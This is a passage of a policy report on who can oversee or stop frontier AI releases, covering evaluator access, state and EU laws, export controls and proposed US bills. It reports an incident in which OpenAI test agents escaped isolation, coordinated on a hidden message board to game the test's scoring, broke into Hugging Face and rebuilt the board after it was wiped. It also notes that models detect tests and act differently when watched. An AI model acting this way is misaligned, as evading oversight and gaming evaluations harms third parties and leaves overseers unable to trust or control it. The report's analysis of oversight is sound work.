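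The permanent, employee-level access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 would go further. Hassabis did not make the same promise for Google, and such a promise could mean less at a platform company. An evaluator with this access at Anthropic could follow a worrying test result up to the chief executive. At Google DeepMind, the same access might cover the laboratory but not the meeting where Alphabet's executives decide what to launch.

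Money and timing limit outside evaluators at both kinds of company. The Safety Index experts noted that Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay outside testers, who may then hesitate to offend a customer. OpenAI told the institute that its own staff had been using a model widely for some time before outside testing finished. Some recent models can also detect tests and behave differently during them. Rost argues that even full access to a model and its training records doesn't solve this problem, because an evaluator can't be sure the model would behave the same way if it didn't detect that it was being watched.

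### Who noticed the Hugging Face break-in?

OpenAI's engineers were the first known to have noticed anything, about two months before an audit revealed what the agents were doing. No outside evaluator, regulator or director is known to have raised the alarm before them. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that when OpenAI rebuilt a service the agents had been using and wiped their message board, the agents made a new one within days of the tests restarting.

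After OpenAI disclosed the July attack, METR published an investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had used the message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action. In September a United Nations scientific panel called the incident an early warning of one way people could lose control of AI.

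Hugging Face could examine its own computers but not OpenAI's. METR could study the agents' reasoning, but only because OpenAI let it. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. In a lawsuit, a court can order a company to hand over documents and its employees to testify under oath, even if the company doesn't want to cooperate. The suit came about four months after the attack, too late to stop it, but it may change how OpenAI runs future tests.

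Ownership could affect whether the public hears about an escape like this one, though it doesn't explain why the agents escaped. OpenAI's agents broke into another company, which had its own records and its own reasons to speak. Google runs far more computers than OpenAI, and agents that escaped from a test there could do a lot of damage without leaving the company. Outsiders would then find out only if Google or one of its employees told them.

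Anthropic and OpenAI do better on whistleblowing, at least on paper, as the only two of the nine companies in the Safety Index to have published a policy on it. Google DeepMind and Meta shared some details of theirs, but the index's experts marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising the company. They also found that OpenAI's record fell short of its policy.

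In October, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told laboratories to report rogue behaviour by their own models and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

### Who can stop a release?

Most of the rules and promises that now apply to frontier developers give outsiders information. Very few let an outsider stop anything.

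| Arrangement | Whom it covers | What outsiders get | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers; the full duties apply above $500 million in revenue | Published framework; incident reports to the state | No; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Published safety plans; incident reports within 72 hours | No; fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
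| EU AI Act | Anyone supplying general-purpose models in the EU | Documents and model access for the European Commission | Yes, within the EU |
| US export-control orders | American developers | Little, since the tests are secret | Yes; used in June 2026 |
| White House accord | Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX | An outside auditor | No |
| Employee-level access | Anthropic and OpenAI | Evaluators inside the company | No |
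| Planned standards body | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Shared standards | Only if its members agree to give it that power |

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, and give staff a way to report dangers anonymously. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the state lets companies design their own precautions because they know the most about the technology, but gives public bodies ways to check their claims. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

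The $500 million revenue threshold includes revenue from a company's affiliates, which slightly strengthens the case for platform ownership. A small laboratory takes on the full duties as soon as a platform company buys it, because the parent's revenue counts. A start-up like Discovery Loop could train a frontier model and have lighter duties until its own revenue passed the threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic are far above the threshold, so they have much the same duties as Google.

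A fine of $1 million won't deter any of them. Alphabet takes in that much revenue in about 80 seconds, and Anthropic in about eight minutes. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what counts as breaking one's own framework, and a vaguely worded framework is harder to break. The definition of a reportable incident is also open to argument. Losing control of a model counts if somebody dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A company's lawyers could easily have decided that some unusual network traffic in May didn't qualify.

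New York came closer to giving the state a veto. A bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the bill close to California's law, but the state still got a new office to oversee developers.

The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model, order its developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. That would be about $12 billion for Alphabet, if the Commission counted the whole group's revenue, and about $2 billion for a company earning at Anthropic's recent rate. A careless release can therefore cost a platform company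 more under European law because of its size. But a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before it releases a model, so officials would usually act after Europeans had begun using it.

Developers can show that they comply with EU AI law by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty. The law still binds Meta, which must show compliance another way. The platform companies again differed more from each other than from the independent developers. At both xAI and Meta, a founder controls the votes.

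The US government provided the clearest case of an outsider stopping a frontier model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, and within days the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it under export-control rules, citing national security. The government later lifted the restrictions. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request until officials had assessed it, and released it publicly on 9 July. The government didn't need agreement from either company's board or investors, and a parent company couldn't have refused on a laboratory's behalf. Both cases involved independent developers, but those developers had the most advanced models while Google was struggling to finish its own.

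This power is real, but it suits only some dangers. Officials were worried about cyberattacks, and export controls are a poor fit for a danger such as a chatbot that encourages suicide. The White House has also kept its framework for evaluating models secret, so outsiders can't tell what would make a model fail. And the government isn't neutral. It buys these models, and Emil Michael, a vice chair of the task force, negotiated for the Pentagon when it was trying to make Anthropic drop its limits on military use.

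The White House accord of September 2026 is not binding, but it now has dates. The six companies agreed to hire an outside auditor and set up an internal team to monitor model safety by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By the end of January 2027, they should have minimum standards for technical controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance. The accord sets no date for the auditors to finish their work. At Meta and SpaceX, the "independent" committee will consist of directors whose seats depend on the founder's votes. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord.

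Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a standards body. Common standards would make it easier to compare a unit of Alphabet with an independent developer, and harder for either to choose the tests that suit it. But a company can ignore a standard it helped to write unless it has signed a contract with penalties. Rosenbacke and colleagues see such a contract as the step between publishing information and passing a law, because it could give an outsider the power to stop a developer before any legislature acts.

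Congress has begun to consider giving the government legal power to block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that would do this and create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model, which Hashim thinks would in effect formalise the administration's current practice. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both bills would have independent organisations do the checking.

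The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before staff use them, as well as before the public does. A veto on releases alone would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents were still being tested. The bill would also let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models improve, and make developers liable for harm their models do to others without being told to. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Most of the other measures would take effect 18 months after the bill became law. The bill has one Republican sponsor so far.
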